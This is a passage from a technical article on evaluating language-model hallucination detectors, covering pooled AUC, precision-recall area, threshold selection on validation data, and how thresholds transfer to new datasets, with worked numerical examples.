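Researchers who test on several datasets sometimes combine all the answers and compute one AUC, which can be higher than the AUC on any single dataset. This could happen with a detector that gives every trivia answer a score of 0.2 and every medical answer a score of 0.8, whether or not the answer is hallucinated.

| Dataset | Hallucinated | Correct | Score of every answer | AUC |
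|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Medicine | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 10 | 10 | – | 0.80 |

Within each dataset, every pair of a hallucinated and a correct answer is tied, so the AUC is 0.50. The pooled set has 100 such pairs. The detector correctly ranks the 64 that pair a hallucinated medical answer with a correct trivia answer, and it misranks the 4 that pair a hallucinated trivia answer with a correct medical one. The other 32 are ties and count half, so the pooled AUC is 0.80. This is higher than 0.50 because the detector separates medicine from trivia and the medical set has more hallucinations.

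Macro-F1 on pooled data can also reward a detector for telling datasets apart rather than detecting hallucinations. A threshold of 0.5 flags all the medical answers and none of the trivia answers, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44 on each dataset but 0.80 on the pool. The same can happen on a benchmark such as RAGTruth, where base rates differ widely between tasks.

The effect depends on the datasets differing in both scores and base rates. If half the answers in each dataset were hallucinated, the pooled AUC in the example would be 0.50. The HaluEval results fit this pattern. The three tasks have AUCs of 0.996, 0.988 and 0.944, which average 0.976, and the pooled AUC is 0.977. Pooling can also lower AUC. If the detector in the example gave the trivia answers 0.8 and the medical answers 0.2, the pooled AUC would be 0.20.

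A pooled AUC is still useful, because one threshold for all topics works only if a score of 0.6 means much the same in medicine as in trivia, and AUC computed separately on each dataset cannot test that. But without the separate figures, a pooled AUC does not show whether a detector recognizes hallucinations or just the kinds of question that models often answer with them.

### The case for AUC and the case against it

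AUC is convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. Semantic entropy over ten sampled answers runs from 0 to ln 10, about 2.30, while a probe's output runs from 0 to 1. Each method needs its own threshold, so a comparison by macro-F1 would partly measure how well those thresholds were chosen. A poor threshold is also easier to fix than a poor ranking of the answers. If a detector has a high AUC and a low macro-F1, a few labelled answers from the new data may be enough to find a better threshold, but no threshold will make a detector useful if its scores are unrelated to whether the answers are true.

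AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes results from different datasets easier to compare, but only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Harder questions usually change more than the number of wrong answers. They may also lead to correct answers that the model is unsure of, which a detector can score like hallucinations.

The main objection to AUC is that it counts thresholds nobody would use. It weights every false positive rate equally, so half of the weight falls on thresholds that flag more than half of all correct answers. In the ten-answer example, B has the higher AUC, but its entire advantage lies at false positive rates above 0.40. A company that won't put warnings on more than one in ten correct answers would do better with A, which catches 80% of hallucinations within that limit, compared with 60% for B.

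That objection is weaker when one detector's curve is higher throughout, because that detector is then the better choice at any threshold. Even so, the company cannot tell from AUC how many of its warnings will be right.

### Precision-recall area and recall at a fixed false positive rate

The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. One common way to compute it is to go down the list, record the precision so far at each hallucinated answer, and average these values. The precisions for A are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.50, which average 0.900. Those for B are 1, 1, 1, 0.80 and 0.71, which average 0.903. B is therefore only slightly ahead of A on this measure, although it had a clear lead on AUC.

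With the base rate at 10%, the figures become 0.82 for A and 0.71 for B. There are now nine correct answers for every hallucinated one, and B ranks some of them near the top of its list, above hallucinated answers. *Resolving power* (2023), citing earlier work by Davis and Goadrich, reports that ROC area and precision-recall area rank two classifiers the same way when one classifier's curve is higher throughout. When the curves cross, the two areas can disagree, and precision-recall area then favours the classifier that does better at low false positive rates.

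Many researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when one class is rare, and it often matches what users want. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that advice in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that this measure is not generally better than AUC for imbalanced data, and that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more frequent. A hallucination detector could then get more credit for progress on a topic with many wrong answers than for equal progress on a topic with few. *Resolving power* adds that the precision-recall curve is imprecise in small or very imbalanced samples.

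Precision-recall area can also appear under another name. The tables in Urlana and colleagues have a column headed "B-ACC", which the captions explain as balanced accuracy, but it behaves like precision-recall area. On the human-labelled MathQA test set, the column is 0.97 for classifiers with an F1 of 0.95, which flagging nearly everything would give, and also for classifiers with an F1 of 0. Both groups have an AUC of 0.50, and their balanced accuracy would also be about 0.50. The chance level of precision-recall area is the base rate, which is about 97% here.

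Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a narrower measure. It is the share of hallucinations a detector catches when it may flag at most, say, 5% of correct answers. An uninformative detector catches 5% on average at that limit, whatever the base rate. With no false alarms allowed, A catches 80% of hallucinations and B catches 60%. They tie at a limit of 20%, and at 40% B catches all of them while A still catches 80%. Because the ranking depends on the limit, the limit has to be chosen for the intended use before anyone looks at the results.

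At a base rate of 1%, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% is correct in only 14% of its flags. *HALT-RAG* (2025), a detector built from existing text-comparison models, constrains precision instead when it sets its threshold. Precision is closer to what a reader of the warnings cares about, but the precision it achieves holds only while the base rate stays the same.

Both approaches also depend on few answers. In a test set with 100 correct answers, a 5% limit means that the six with the highest scores determine where the threshold can go, so a different sample could move it considerably.

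## Choosing the threshold on in-distribution validation data

Researchers usually choose a detector's threshold on a validation split, drawn from the same dataset and language model as the training data.

### The selection procedure

To choose a threshold by macro-F1, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Score every validation answer with the finished detector and sort the answers by score.
2. List the possible cuts. There is one between each pair of adjacent, different scores, one above the highest score (flag nothing) and one below the lowest (flag everything).
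3. Compute macro-F1 at each cut.
4. Keep the cut with the highest macro-F1. If several cuts tie, apply a rule written down beforehand.
5. Put the threshold midway between the scores on either side of the cut, and freeze it.
6. Score the test answers, apply the frozen threshold once and report the result.

No other thresholds need to be tried, because every value between two adjacent scores flags the same answers. The search takes a single pass through the sorted list, since lowering the threshold past a hallucinated answer turns one false negative into a true positive, and lowering it past a correct answer turns one true negative into a false positive.

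Suppose the validation set has eight answers. The four hallucinated ones score 0.91, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.55, and the four correct ones score 0.62, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.09.

| Answers flagged | Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.87 |
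| 4 | 0.585 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.295 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 8 | below 0.09 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Two thresholds tie at a macro-F1 of 0.87. A threshold of 0.69 misses one of the four hallucinations, while 0.465 catches all four but raises one false alarm. If ties go to the lower threshold because a miss is considered more harmful, the choice is 0.465.

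Suppose the hallucinated answers in the test set score 0.88, 0.52 and 0.44, and the correct ones score 0.70, 0.30 and 0.17. The frozen threshold flags three answers, two of them hallucinated, for a macro-F1 of 0.67. The other tied threshold would have given 0.49. A threshold of 0.37 would have given 0.83, but nobody could have known that without the test labels.

*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* gives its full tie-breaking rules. Each test item pairs a true statement about a video with an altered one, and a detector succeeds only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the altered one. The algorithm keeps the threshold with the most successes. It breaks ties by the lower of the acceptance and rejection accuracies, then by their average, then by closeness to the midpoint between the median scores of the true and altered statements, and finally in favour of the lower threshold.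 The table compares four detectors' success rates on the 100 validation pairs and the 800 test pairs.

| Detector | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| PAC-S | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Owl-Con | 38.0% | 33.1% |
| FIFA | 36.0% | 34.6% |

All four detectors did worse on the test pairs, and the top two swapped places. With 100 validation pairs, a rate of 38% has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of the drops is convincing on its own. Some drop is expected, though, because the highest of many noisy validation results is partly due to luck.

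### Where the best threshold falls

A detector's scores are calibrated probabilities if they match how often answers are hallucinated, so that, for example, 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are hallucinated. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for such scores the threshold with the highest positive-class F1 is half of that F1.

Positive-class F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of flagged answers plus the number of hallucinated ones. Flagging one more answer, with probability *p* of being hallucinated, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is larger than the current F1. To maximize F1, a detector should therefore flag answers whose *p* is above half the best F1 it can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5. A weak detector whose best F1 is 0.60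 should flag any answer with more than a 30% chance of being hallucinated.

Whether an answer is flagged therefore depends on the other answers in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. If all the other items in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same item is not flagged.

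The same rule explains why an uninformative detector gets its best positive-class F1 by flagging every answer, which Lipton and colleagues also proved. If the detector is calibrated, it gives every answer the base rate *b* as its probability. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), and *b* is always more than half of that, so every answer is above the threshold. In their case study, which assigns 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles, a rare term whose predictive features had been lost would be assigned frequently for this reason.

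*HALT-RAG* calibrates its scores and reports a positive-class F1 for each of three tasks, so its thresholds can be compared with the half-F1 rule.

| Task | Best F1 | Half of it | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.776 | 0.388 | 0.377 |
| Question answering | 0.979 | 0.489 | 0.395 |
| Dialogue | 0.739 | 0.370 | 0.421 |

The summarization threshold is close to the prediction. In question answering, the detector separates the two classes almost perfectly, so there can be few answers with scores between 0.395 and 0.489, and the exact threshold hardly affects the results. The dialogue threshold is higher than predicted, probably because the paper also requires a precision of at least 0.70, and dialogue precision is only 0.706.

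Macro-F1 needs a different formula. The derivation that follows is the author's own, not one from Lipton and colleagues, though it uses the same idea of flagging one more answer. Let *n* be the number of answers, *a* the number flagged plus the number hallucinated, and *b* from here to the end of the derivation the number unflagged plus the number correct, so that a + b = 2n. Then

F_pos = 2TP / a

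F_neg = 2TN / b

Macro-F1 = TP / a + TN / b

Flagging one more answer with probability *p* of being hallucinated raises TP by *p* on average and *a* by 1. It lowers TN by 1 − p on average and *b* by 1. In a large set, the first term of macro-F1 changes by (p − F_pos/2) / a, and the second by (F_neg/2 − (1 − p)) / b. Setting the sum of the two changes to zero and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

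p* = [b · F_pos + a · (2 − F_neg)] / 4n

This is a weighted average of F_pos/2, the best threshold for positive-class F1, and 1 − F_neg/2, the best threshold for the F1 of correct answers. In the symmetric case, where half the answers are hallucinated, half are flagged and the two F1 scores are equal, a = b = n. The F1 scores then cancel, so p* = 0.5 however good or bad the detector is.

In other cases, p* can be above or below 0.5. Suppose a calibrated detector sorts 1,000 answers into five groups: 600 answers with a 90% probability of being hallucinated, 150 with 70%, 100 with 50%, 100 with 30% and 50 with 10%. The base rate is 73%. The last column, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

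| Groups flagged | Precision | Recall | FPR | Positive-class F1 | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% only | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.72 | **0.52** |
| 70% and above | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.87 | **0.75** | 0.49 |
| 50% and above | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.57 | **0.88** | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 30% and above | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| all | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

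Positive-class F1 is highest when the detector flags the 50% group, whose answers are as likely to be wrong as right, and every group above it. This matches the threshold of 0.44 that the formula gives. For macro-F1, the formula gives 0.62, so the 50% group would get no warning.

An uninformative calibrated detector has to flag either every answer or none. To maximize macro-F1, it would flag every answer when the base rate of hallucination is above 50% and none when it is below.

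Neither formula replaces the search, since few detectors are well calibrated. The formulas are useful as a check, because a chosen threshold far from the predicted one suggests that the scores are not calibrated or that the optimum is very flat. The search does not need calibrated scores. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) showed that no classifier has a higher positive-class F1 than the best threshold on the true probabilities, and that any score that ranks answers in the same order can reach the same F1 at its own best threshold.

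That result assumes a correct ranking, which a simple probe may not produce. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, argue that thresholding the scores of an ordinarily trained classifier can give a lower F1 than the best its model family could reach. They train several classifiers with different penalties for misses and false alarms, and keep the one with the highest F1. For a probe, this would mean choosing both the penalty and the threshold on the validation split.

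### Youden's J and other rules

J in the table is Youden's J. The threshold that maximizes it also maximizes balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2. With calibrated probabilities, that threshold is the base rate. In the example the base rate is 0.73, so the 70% group is not flagged.

Chauhan (2026) argues in *DECK* for choosing thresholds by J rather than F1. *DECK* sorts wrong answers into four types according to whether the language model repeats the answer when asked again and how much probability it gives the words. Each of these two scores needs a threshold. In six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, thresholds chosen by positive-class F1 flagged every answer on both scores, which put all the answers in one type and made the classification useless. All six came from datasets where at least two-thirds of the answers were hallucinated. Thresholds chosen by J did not put all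 the answers in one type.

This is a good argument against positive-class F1 but a weaker one against macro-F1. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions, about 93% of Llama-3-8B's answers counted as hallucinated. Flagging all of them gives a positive-class F1 of 0.96 but a macro-F1 of 0.48, so a detector with any real signal has a good chance of beating that macro-F1. J has a drawback too, because at this base rate a calibrated detector whose threshold maximizes J would not flag an answer with a 90% chance of being wrong, since that is slightly below the dataset's average. At a base rate of 5%, it would flag answers that are 94% likely to be right.

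A limit on false alarms avoids the base rate altogether, because the threshold can be set using correct answers alone. The simplest version sets the threshold so that 10% of the correct validation answers lie above it. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the idea a statistical guarantee by means of conformal p-values. The p-value of a new score is

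(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration scores)

where the calibration scores come from cases without hallucinations. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 10% limit, a detector with a single score flags a new case if at most 99 calibration scores are as high or higher.

Their method combines several scores, which would raise too many false alarms if each had its own 10% limit. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each position. With five scores, a total limit of 10% and no extra safety margin, the method flags a case if any p-value is within its limit, which rises from 0.009 for the smallest to 0.018 for the second and 0.044 for the fifth. A case can therefore be flagged because of one extreme score or five moderately high ones.

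The guarantee is that the false alarm rate stays within the limit with a chosen high probability over the draw of the calibration set. This requires a large enough calibration set, and new cases without hallucinations must resemble those in it. Size matters because the threshold depends on which cases are in the calibration set. For one score and a 10% limit, the true false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000.

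Each case in the experiments is a prompt rather than a single answer. A prompt counted as free of hallucination if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers (16 on HaluEval) overlapped sufficiently with the reference. At a 10% false alarm rate on HaluEval with Llama-2-13B, the combined method caught 75.7% of the prompts that failed this test, compared with 71.8% for the best single score. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, the margin was under one percentage point.

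One of the single scores in that last test, based on word overlap between sampled answers, had an AUC of 0.86 but caught no hallucinations at the 10% limit, probably because many prompts tied for the highest score. If more than 10% of the hallucination-free prompts are in that tie, any threshold that flags the tied prompts breaks the limit, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The AUC does not reveal this problem, but checking the possible thresholds on the validation data would.

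A precision floor, as in HALT-RAG, instead requires a minimum share of warnings to be correct. It rules out flagging every answer only if it is above the base rate of hallucinations. HALT-RAG's floor of 0.70 does so on HaluEval, where half the answers are hallucinated, but not in the five-group example, where flagging everything already has a precision of 0.73.

Setting the threshold at the midpoint of the score range requires no labels, but the midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest scores. In the eight-answer example, the midpoint is 0.50, which happens to flag the same answers as 0.465. If the score had no upper limit and a ninth answer scored 3.0, the midpoint would rise to about 1.55 and the detector would flag only that answer.

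### What summarization research did about thresholds

*SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) combines six datasets for checking summaries against news articles, in which the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. It uses balanced accuracy as the main measure, so that always guessing the larger class scores 50%, and AUC as a secondary measure. It selects a separate threshold for each method on each dataset, using a validation split of 634 to 1,281 summaries. The paper's best detector averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method.

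These figures apply to a user who has several hundred labelled summaries from each source. Later benchmarks moved away from that assumption. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) used as its main measure AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The AggreFact benchmark (Tang, Goyal et al., 2023) reported results both with one threshold per dataset and with a single shared threshold. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 instead of tuning a threshold for each dataset.

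Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset shows how well a detector can perform when tuned to that dataset, while a shared threshold shows whether its scores mean the same thing across datasets. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is closest to the situation of a user with no labels, but it penalizes a detector that ranks summaries well if its scores are generally too high or too low.

Recent work on hallucination detectors still uses all of these practices. The video study uses one frozen threshold per detector for all its tasks and error categories. HALT-RAG tunes a threshold for each task. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli report AUC together with the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. Chauhan fits a separate threshold for each combination of model and dataset. Four papers are too few to show which practice is most common, but they do show that two figures called "accuracy" or "F1" may rest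 on very different amounts of tuning.

### Ways the choice goes wrong

The most obvious mistake is to choose the threshold on the test answers. In the eight-answer example, this would have raised the test result from 0.67 to 0.83. The effect shrinks as the test set grows, because a single number cannot fit much of the noise in thousands of answers. HALT-RAG scores each answer with a classifier that was not trained on that answer, but it appears to choose its thresholds on the same predictions it uses to report results. The resulting bias is probably small, but the paper gives no separate test result to confirm this.

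Researchers usually choose more than a threshold. Chauhan also picked the best of several scoring methods on the data used to evaluate them. A second analysis in the paper partly checks whether this kind of selection inflates results. In it, Chauhan picked the best of four judge models on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The held-out AUC was higher than the best judge's AUC on the full data in six of the twelve conditions and lower in the other six, and the average difference was close to zero. Choosing among four judges therefore did little visible harm here. The risk grows with the number of options, and a researcher probing a large language model may have dozens of layers to choose from.

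In Chauhan's probe experiment, reporting only the best layer without correcting for the selection would have overstated the evidence for transfer, even though only four layers were tried. Probes trained on TriviaQA had similar AUCs on held-out TriviaQA answers at every layer, from 0.70 to 0.74, but their AUCs on SelfAware ranged from 0.43 to 0.63. Two of the four SelfAware AUCs had 95% intervals that excluded 0.5. After a correction for trying four layers, only one did, with a lower limit of 0.51.

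Test labels can leak into the choice of a score's direction in the same way. For GPT-4o's answers on SelfAware, 13 of the 15 scoring methods had an AUC below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate hallucinated answers as more trustworthy than correct ones. P(True), which asks the model how likely its own answer is to be true, had the lowest AUC, at 0.33. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.67. But P(True) worked in the intended direction for GPT-4o on the other three datasets, so a researcher could only have learned to reverse it from SelfAware's labels. Picking the better direction after seeing the labels improves the result even for a useless score. With a standard error of about 0.035, as in these tests, a score with a true AUC of 0.50 would get about 0.53 on average.

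Leakage can also occur before scoring, if versions of the same question fall into different splits. A dataset may contain paraphrases of a question, several sampled answers to it, or a correct and a hallucinated answer as a pair. If some of these are in the training split and others in the test split, a probe can learn that the model gets that question wrong and appear to detect hallucinations. Splitting by question prevents this by keeping all versions together. The same applies to documents. Laban and colleagues split three of their datasets by putting even-numbered summaries in the validation set and odd-numbered ones in the test set, although such datasets often contain several summaries of the same article. The effect should be limited, because their detectors were trained on other data and the validation split was used only to choose the threshold.

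Small samples give noisy estimates even when the splits are clean. A recall of 0.80 measured on 100 hallucinated answers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the true recall could easily be between 0.72 and 0.88. Halving the error takes four times as many hallucinated answers. The size of each class matters, rather than the size of the whole set. A validation set of 1,000 answers with a base rate of 5% has only 50 hallucinations, so a measured recall of 0.80 would have a standard error of 0.057.

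The bounds from Ye and colleagues also suggest that a rare positive class needs more data. One bound limits how far a measured positive-class F1 can be from its long-run value. At 95% confidence, it starts to apply at about 150 answers if half are hallucinated, and at about 3,800 if one in ten is. With 10,000 answers, half hallucinated, it still allows an error of 0.21. These are worst-case figures, and real errors are usually much smaller.

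The best threshold can be uncertain even when performance is well estimated. If macro-F1 is nearly flat for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, one sample may put the best threshold at 0.35 and another at 0.55. These two thresholds may still produce quite different numbers of warnings, so a user who cares about false alarms should look at the whole flat region, not only its highest point.

### Cross-fitting and the bootstrap

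Cross-fitting lets a researcher use every labelled answer for both choosing and testing thresholds, without testing any threshold on the answers used to choose it. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, chooses a threshold on four of them, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Every answer then has a verdict from a threshold chosen without its label, and the researcher computes one macro-F1 from the pooled verdicts.

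The eight-answer example can be cross-fitted by leaving out one answer at a time. Without the hallucinated answer scored 0.55, a threshold of 0.69 separates the other seven perfectly, but the detector then misses the left-out answer. Without the correct answer scored 0.62, a threshold of 0.465 separates the rest perfectly, but the left-out answer becomes a false alarm. The other six answers are classified correctly when left out. The cross-fitted macro-F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.87 when the same answers are used to both choose and test the threshold.

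Chauhan used five-fold cross-fitting to check the thresholds chosen with J. The most common type of answer stayed the same in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was HaluEval with Llama-3-8B, where one score had two almost equally good thresholds, at about 0.11 and 0.31. Two of the five folds used the higher one, which was enough to change the most common type.

If the detector is trained, the training and the choices of layer and score direction must be repeated for each fold without the left-out answers. Otherwise those answers influence the detector they are used to evaluate. Cross-fitting also produces five thresholds. The usual solution is to select a final threshold on all the data and treat the cross-fitted result as an estimate of how well the procedure works, not as a test of that exact threshold.

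The bootstrap measures how much the results would vary from sample to sample. The researcher draws a new validation set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. Repeating the threshold search on 1,000 such sets shows how much the chosen threshold varies. The choice is stable if the thresholds cluster around one value, while two clusters would indicate a near-tie like the one in Chauhan's data. When several answers belong to the same question, the researcher should draw whole questions, because treating related answers as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

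Resampling the test set with the threshold held fixed gives an interval for the reported score. In the video study, these intervals run from 31.3% to 38.0% for FIFA and from 29.9% to 36.4% for Owl-Con, so FIFA's small lead on the test pairs may be due to chance. The intervals do not include the uncertainty from choosing the thresholds on 100 validation pairs. Including it would require resampling the validation pairs too and selecting the threshold again in each round.

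The better way to compare two detectors is to resample the same items for both and record the difference in their scores each time, because hard items tend to lower both scores. Laban and colleagues used bootstrap tests on each of their six datasets, correcting for the number of comparisons. Their detectors were significantly better than the best earlier method on four datasets, worse on one and level on the other.

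Both techniques reuse the source dataset. They can show that a threshold is unstable on that dataset, but a stable threshold may still fail on answers from outside it.

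## What happens to a fixed threshold on new data

The source includes a detector's training data and the validation data used to choose its threshold, and the target is the new data. Researchers choose a transferred threshold on the source and apply it to the target unchanged. The target-best threshold gives the highest macro-F1 on the target, and finding it requires target labels. The difference in target macro-F1 between the two thresholds is how much the detector loses by keeping its old threshold.

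### What can change between source and target

The base rate of hallucination can change, for example when a detector tuned on trivia is applied to medical questions that the language model gets wrong more often. The scores can shift or spread out, for example when a probe gives every answer in an unfamiliar field a higher score. The ordering can get worse, so that hallucinated answers outscore correct ones less often.

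AUC falls only when the detector gets worse at ranking hallucinated answers against correct ones. A change in the base rate alone does not affect it, and neither does shifting or stretching every score by the same amount.

Suppose half of the answers in the source data are hallucinated. Correct answers have scores distributed as N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and hallucinated answers have scores distributed as N(2,1). A threshold of 1, halfway between the means, flags 84% of hallucinated answers and 16% of correct ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one. The difference between their scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is 0.92. The table shows what happens when the target data differ from the source data in one way.

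| Target | AUC | Macro-F1 at the transferred threshold of 1 | Target-best threshold | Macro-F1 there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 10% of answers hallucinated | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 added to every score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.84 |
| Every score doubled | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Hallucinated answers at N(1,1) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

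With 1.5 added to every score, the old threshold catches 99% of hallucinations but also flags 69% of correct answers. Raising the threshold by 1.5 fully restores the original performance. In the last row, the scores of hallucinated answers are closer to those of correct answers, and no threshold achieves more than 0.69.

Any one of the three figures can mislead on its own. Macro-F1 at the transferred threshold ranks the shifted detector (0.60) below the one with worse ordering (0.66), although a new threshold would fully restore only the shifted detector's performance. AUC and target-best macro-F1 show no loss for the shifted detector, even though a user who kept the old threshold would get warnings on most correct answers. Together, the three figures show how much of a loss comes from the threshold and how much from the ordering.

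The base rate needs to be reported with these figures, since changing only the base rate, to 10%, lowers the target-best macro-F1 from 0.84 to 0.78. It also matters whether the errors are mostly missed hallucinations or false alarms. Subtracting 1.5 from every score also gives a macro-F1 of 0.60, but the detector then misses 69% of hallucinations and flags almost no correct answers.

Real data rarely change in only one way. Harder questions can both raise the base rate of hallucinations and make the detector worse at ranking them above correct answers. A single threshold used for many datasets, as in one version of AggreFact, is exposed to all three changes.

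### A matrix dominated by base rates

*HalluScan* directly tests how thresholds transfer between datasets, using six detection methods and three datasets: ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), Natural Questions (real search queries) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For each method, it takes the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applies it to all three. The table gives positive-class F1 averaged over the six methods, with each dataset's base rate in brackets. The last row is not in the paper and is calculated from the base rates alone.

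| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge (2.5%) | Natural Questions (74%) | TruthfulQA (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Flagging every answer gives much the same pattern as using the thresholds from Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, which seem to transfer perfectly to each other and to fail on ARC-Challenge. On the two datasets with many hallucinations, flagging every answer scores higher than those thresholds. A threshold that flags nearly everything will appear to transfer to any dataset where nearly everything is hallucinated. *HalluScan* attributes the pattern mainly to class frequencies, and the last row supports that explanation.

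The 0.85 on TruthfulQA is odd, because the threshold chosen on TruthfulQA itself should have done at least about as well as flagging everything. The search probably left out very low thresholds for some of the methods.

The low scores on ARC-Challenge are also weak evidence about the quality of the detectors. At a base rate of 2.5%, even the 80%/20% detector from the earlier examples would have an F1 of only 0.17. Self-consistency, which measures agreement among five sampled answers, had an AUC of 0.93 on this dataset.

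In the top row, thresholds chosen on datasets where hallucinations are rare gave an F1 of about 0.4 on datasets where they are common. If precision was near the base rate, a detector with that F1 caught only about a quarter of the hallucinations. A user who applied such a threshold to harder questions would see few warnings and might conclude that the answers were mostly sound.

These results come from 600 responses by four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Only five of the 200 ARC-Challenge answers are hallucinated, so the thresholds chosen there and the AUC of 0.93 depend on those five. That is surprisingly few for models of this size, and the labelling may have been lenient. Three of the six methods tended to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones, and *HalluScan* reversed their scores after the results showed this.

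### When the ordering transfers and the threshold does not

A test with equal base rates can separate a shift in scores from a change in base rate. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on detectors that check whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on keeping personal data. Although these are not hallucination detectors, the main one is a common type of probe. It finds the direction in a language model's activations from the average violating case to the average compliant one, and scores a new case by how far it lies along that direction.

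The benchmark has 20 regulatory domains, and half of the cases are violations. Sadhu and colleagues applied the direction and threshold from each domain to every other domain, which gives 380 ordered pairs. A false alarm here is a compliant case flagged as a violation.

| Measure | Within a domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False alarm rate at a threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7%; 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
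| Accuracy at a threshold midway between the classes | 0.903 | 0.880 on average; 0.556 in the worst cases |

The ranking of cases stayed almost the same on new data, with an AUC of at least 0.79 for every pair. The fixed threshold worked well on a typical pair, but in about one pair in twenty it flagged more than a quarter of the compliant cases. These failures are hard to see in the average accuracy, which fell by only about two points. Noise probably explains some of them, since the smallest domain has only 16 test pairs, but the base rate does not, because the classes are balanced. A conformal limit on false alarms could fail in the same way.

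The domains also have a lot in common. All the cases come from one benchmark with a single template, and a model that only counts words reaches an AUC of 0.896 within domains. When Sadhu and colleagues fitted the probe on compliance data and tested it on benchmarks of harmful content, AUC fell to 0.55. The reverse transfer gave 0.48. Both values are close to chance, so a new threshold would help little.

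Mathematics problems are a more favourable case. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe to estimate, at every token, the probability that a language model's final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the model stops and gives no answer. They moved the probe and its threshold between GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, and OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems. OlympiadBench is much harder. Phi-3-mini, one of their two models, got 84% of its problems wrong, compared with 13% on GSM8K.

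Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among those the model gave. By this measure, the probe trained on GSM8K nearly matched one trained on OlympiadBench at every abstention rate when tested on OlympiadBench. The gap was slightly larger when the OlympiadBench probe was tested on GSM8K, but that probe still beat all the baselines, including probes that decide at one fixed point and models fine-tuned to abstain.

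This is good evidence that the ordering transferred, but weaker evidence about the threshold, because Davidov and colleagues do not report how often the transferred threshold led the model to abstain on the other dataset. A threshold meant to withhold 10% of answers might have withheld 50%. They do report that the abstention rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its target on average, but they chose that threshold on a random half of a test set and applied it to the other half, so the result measures sampling noise within a dataset rather than transfer to a new one.

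### Thresholds for counting errors

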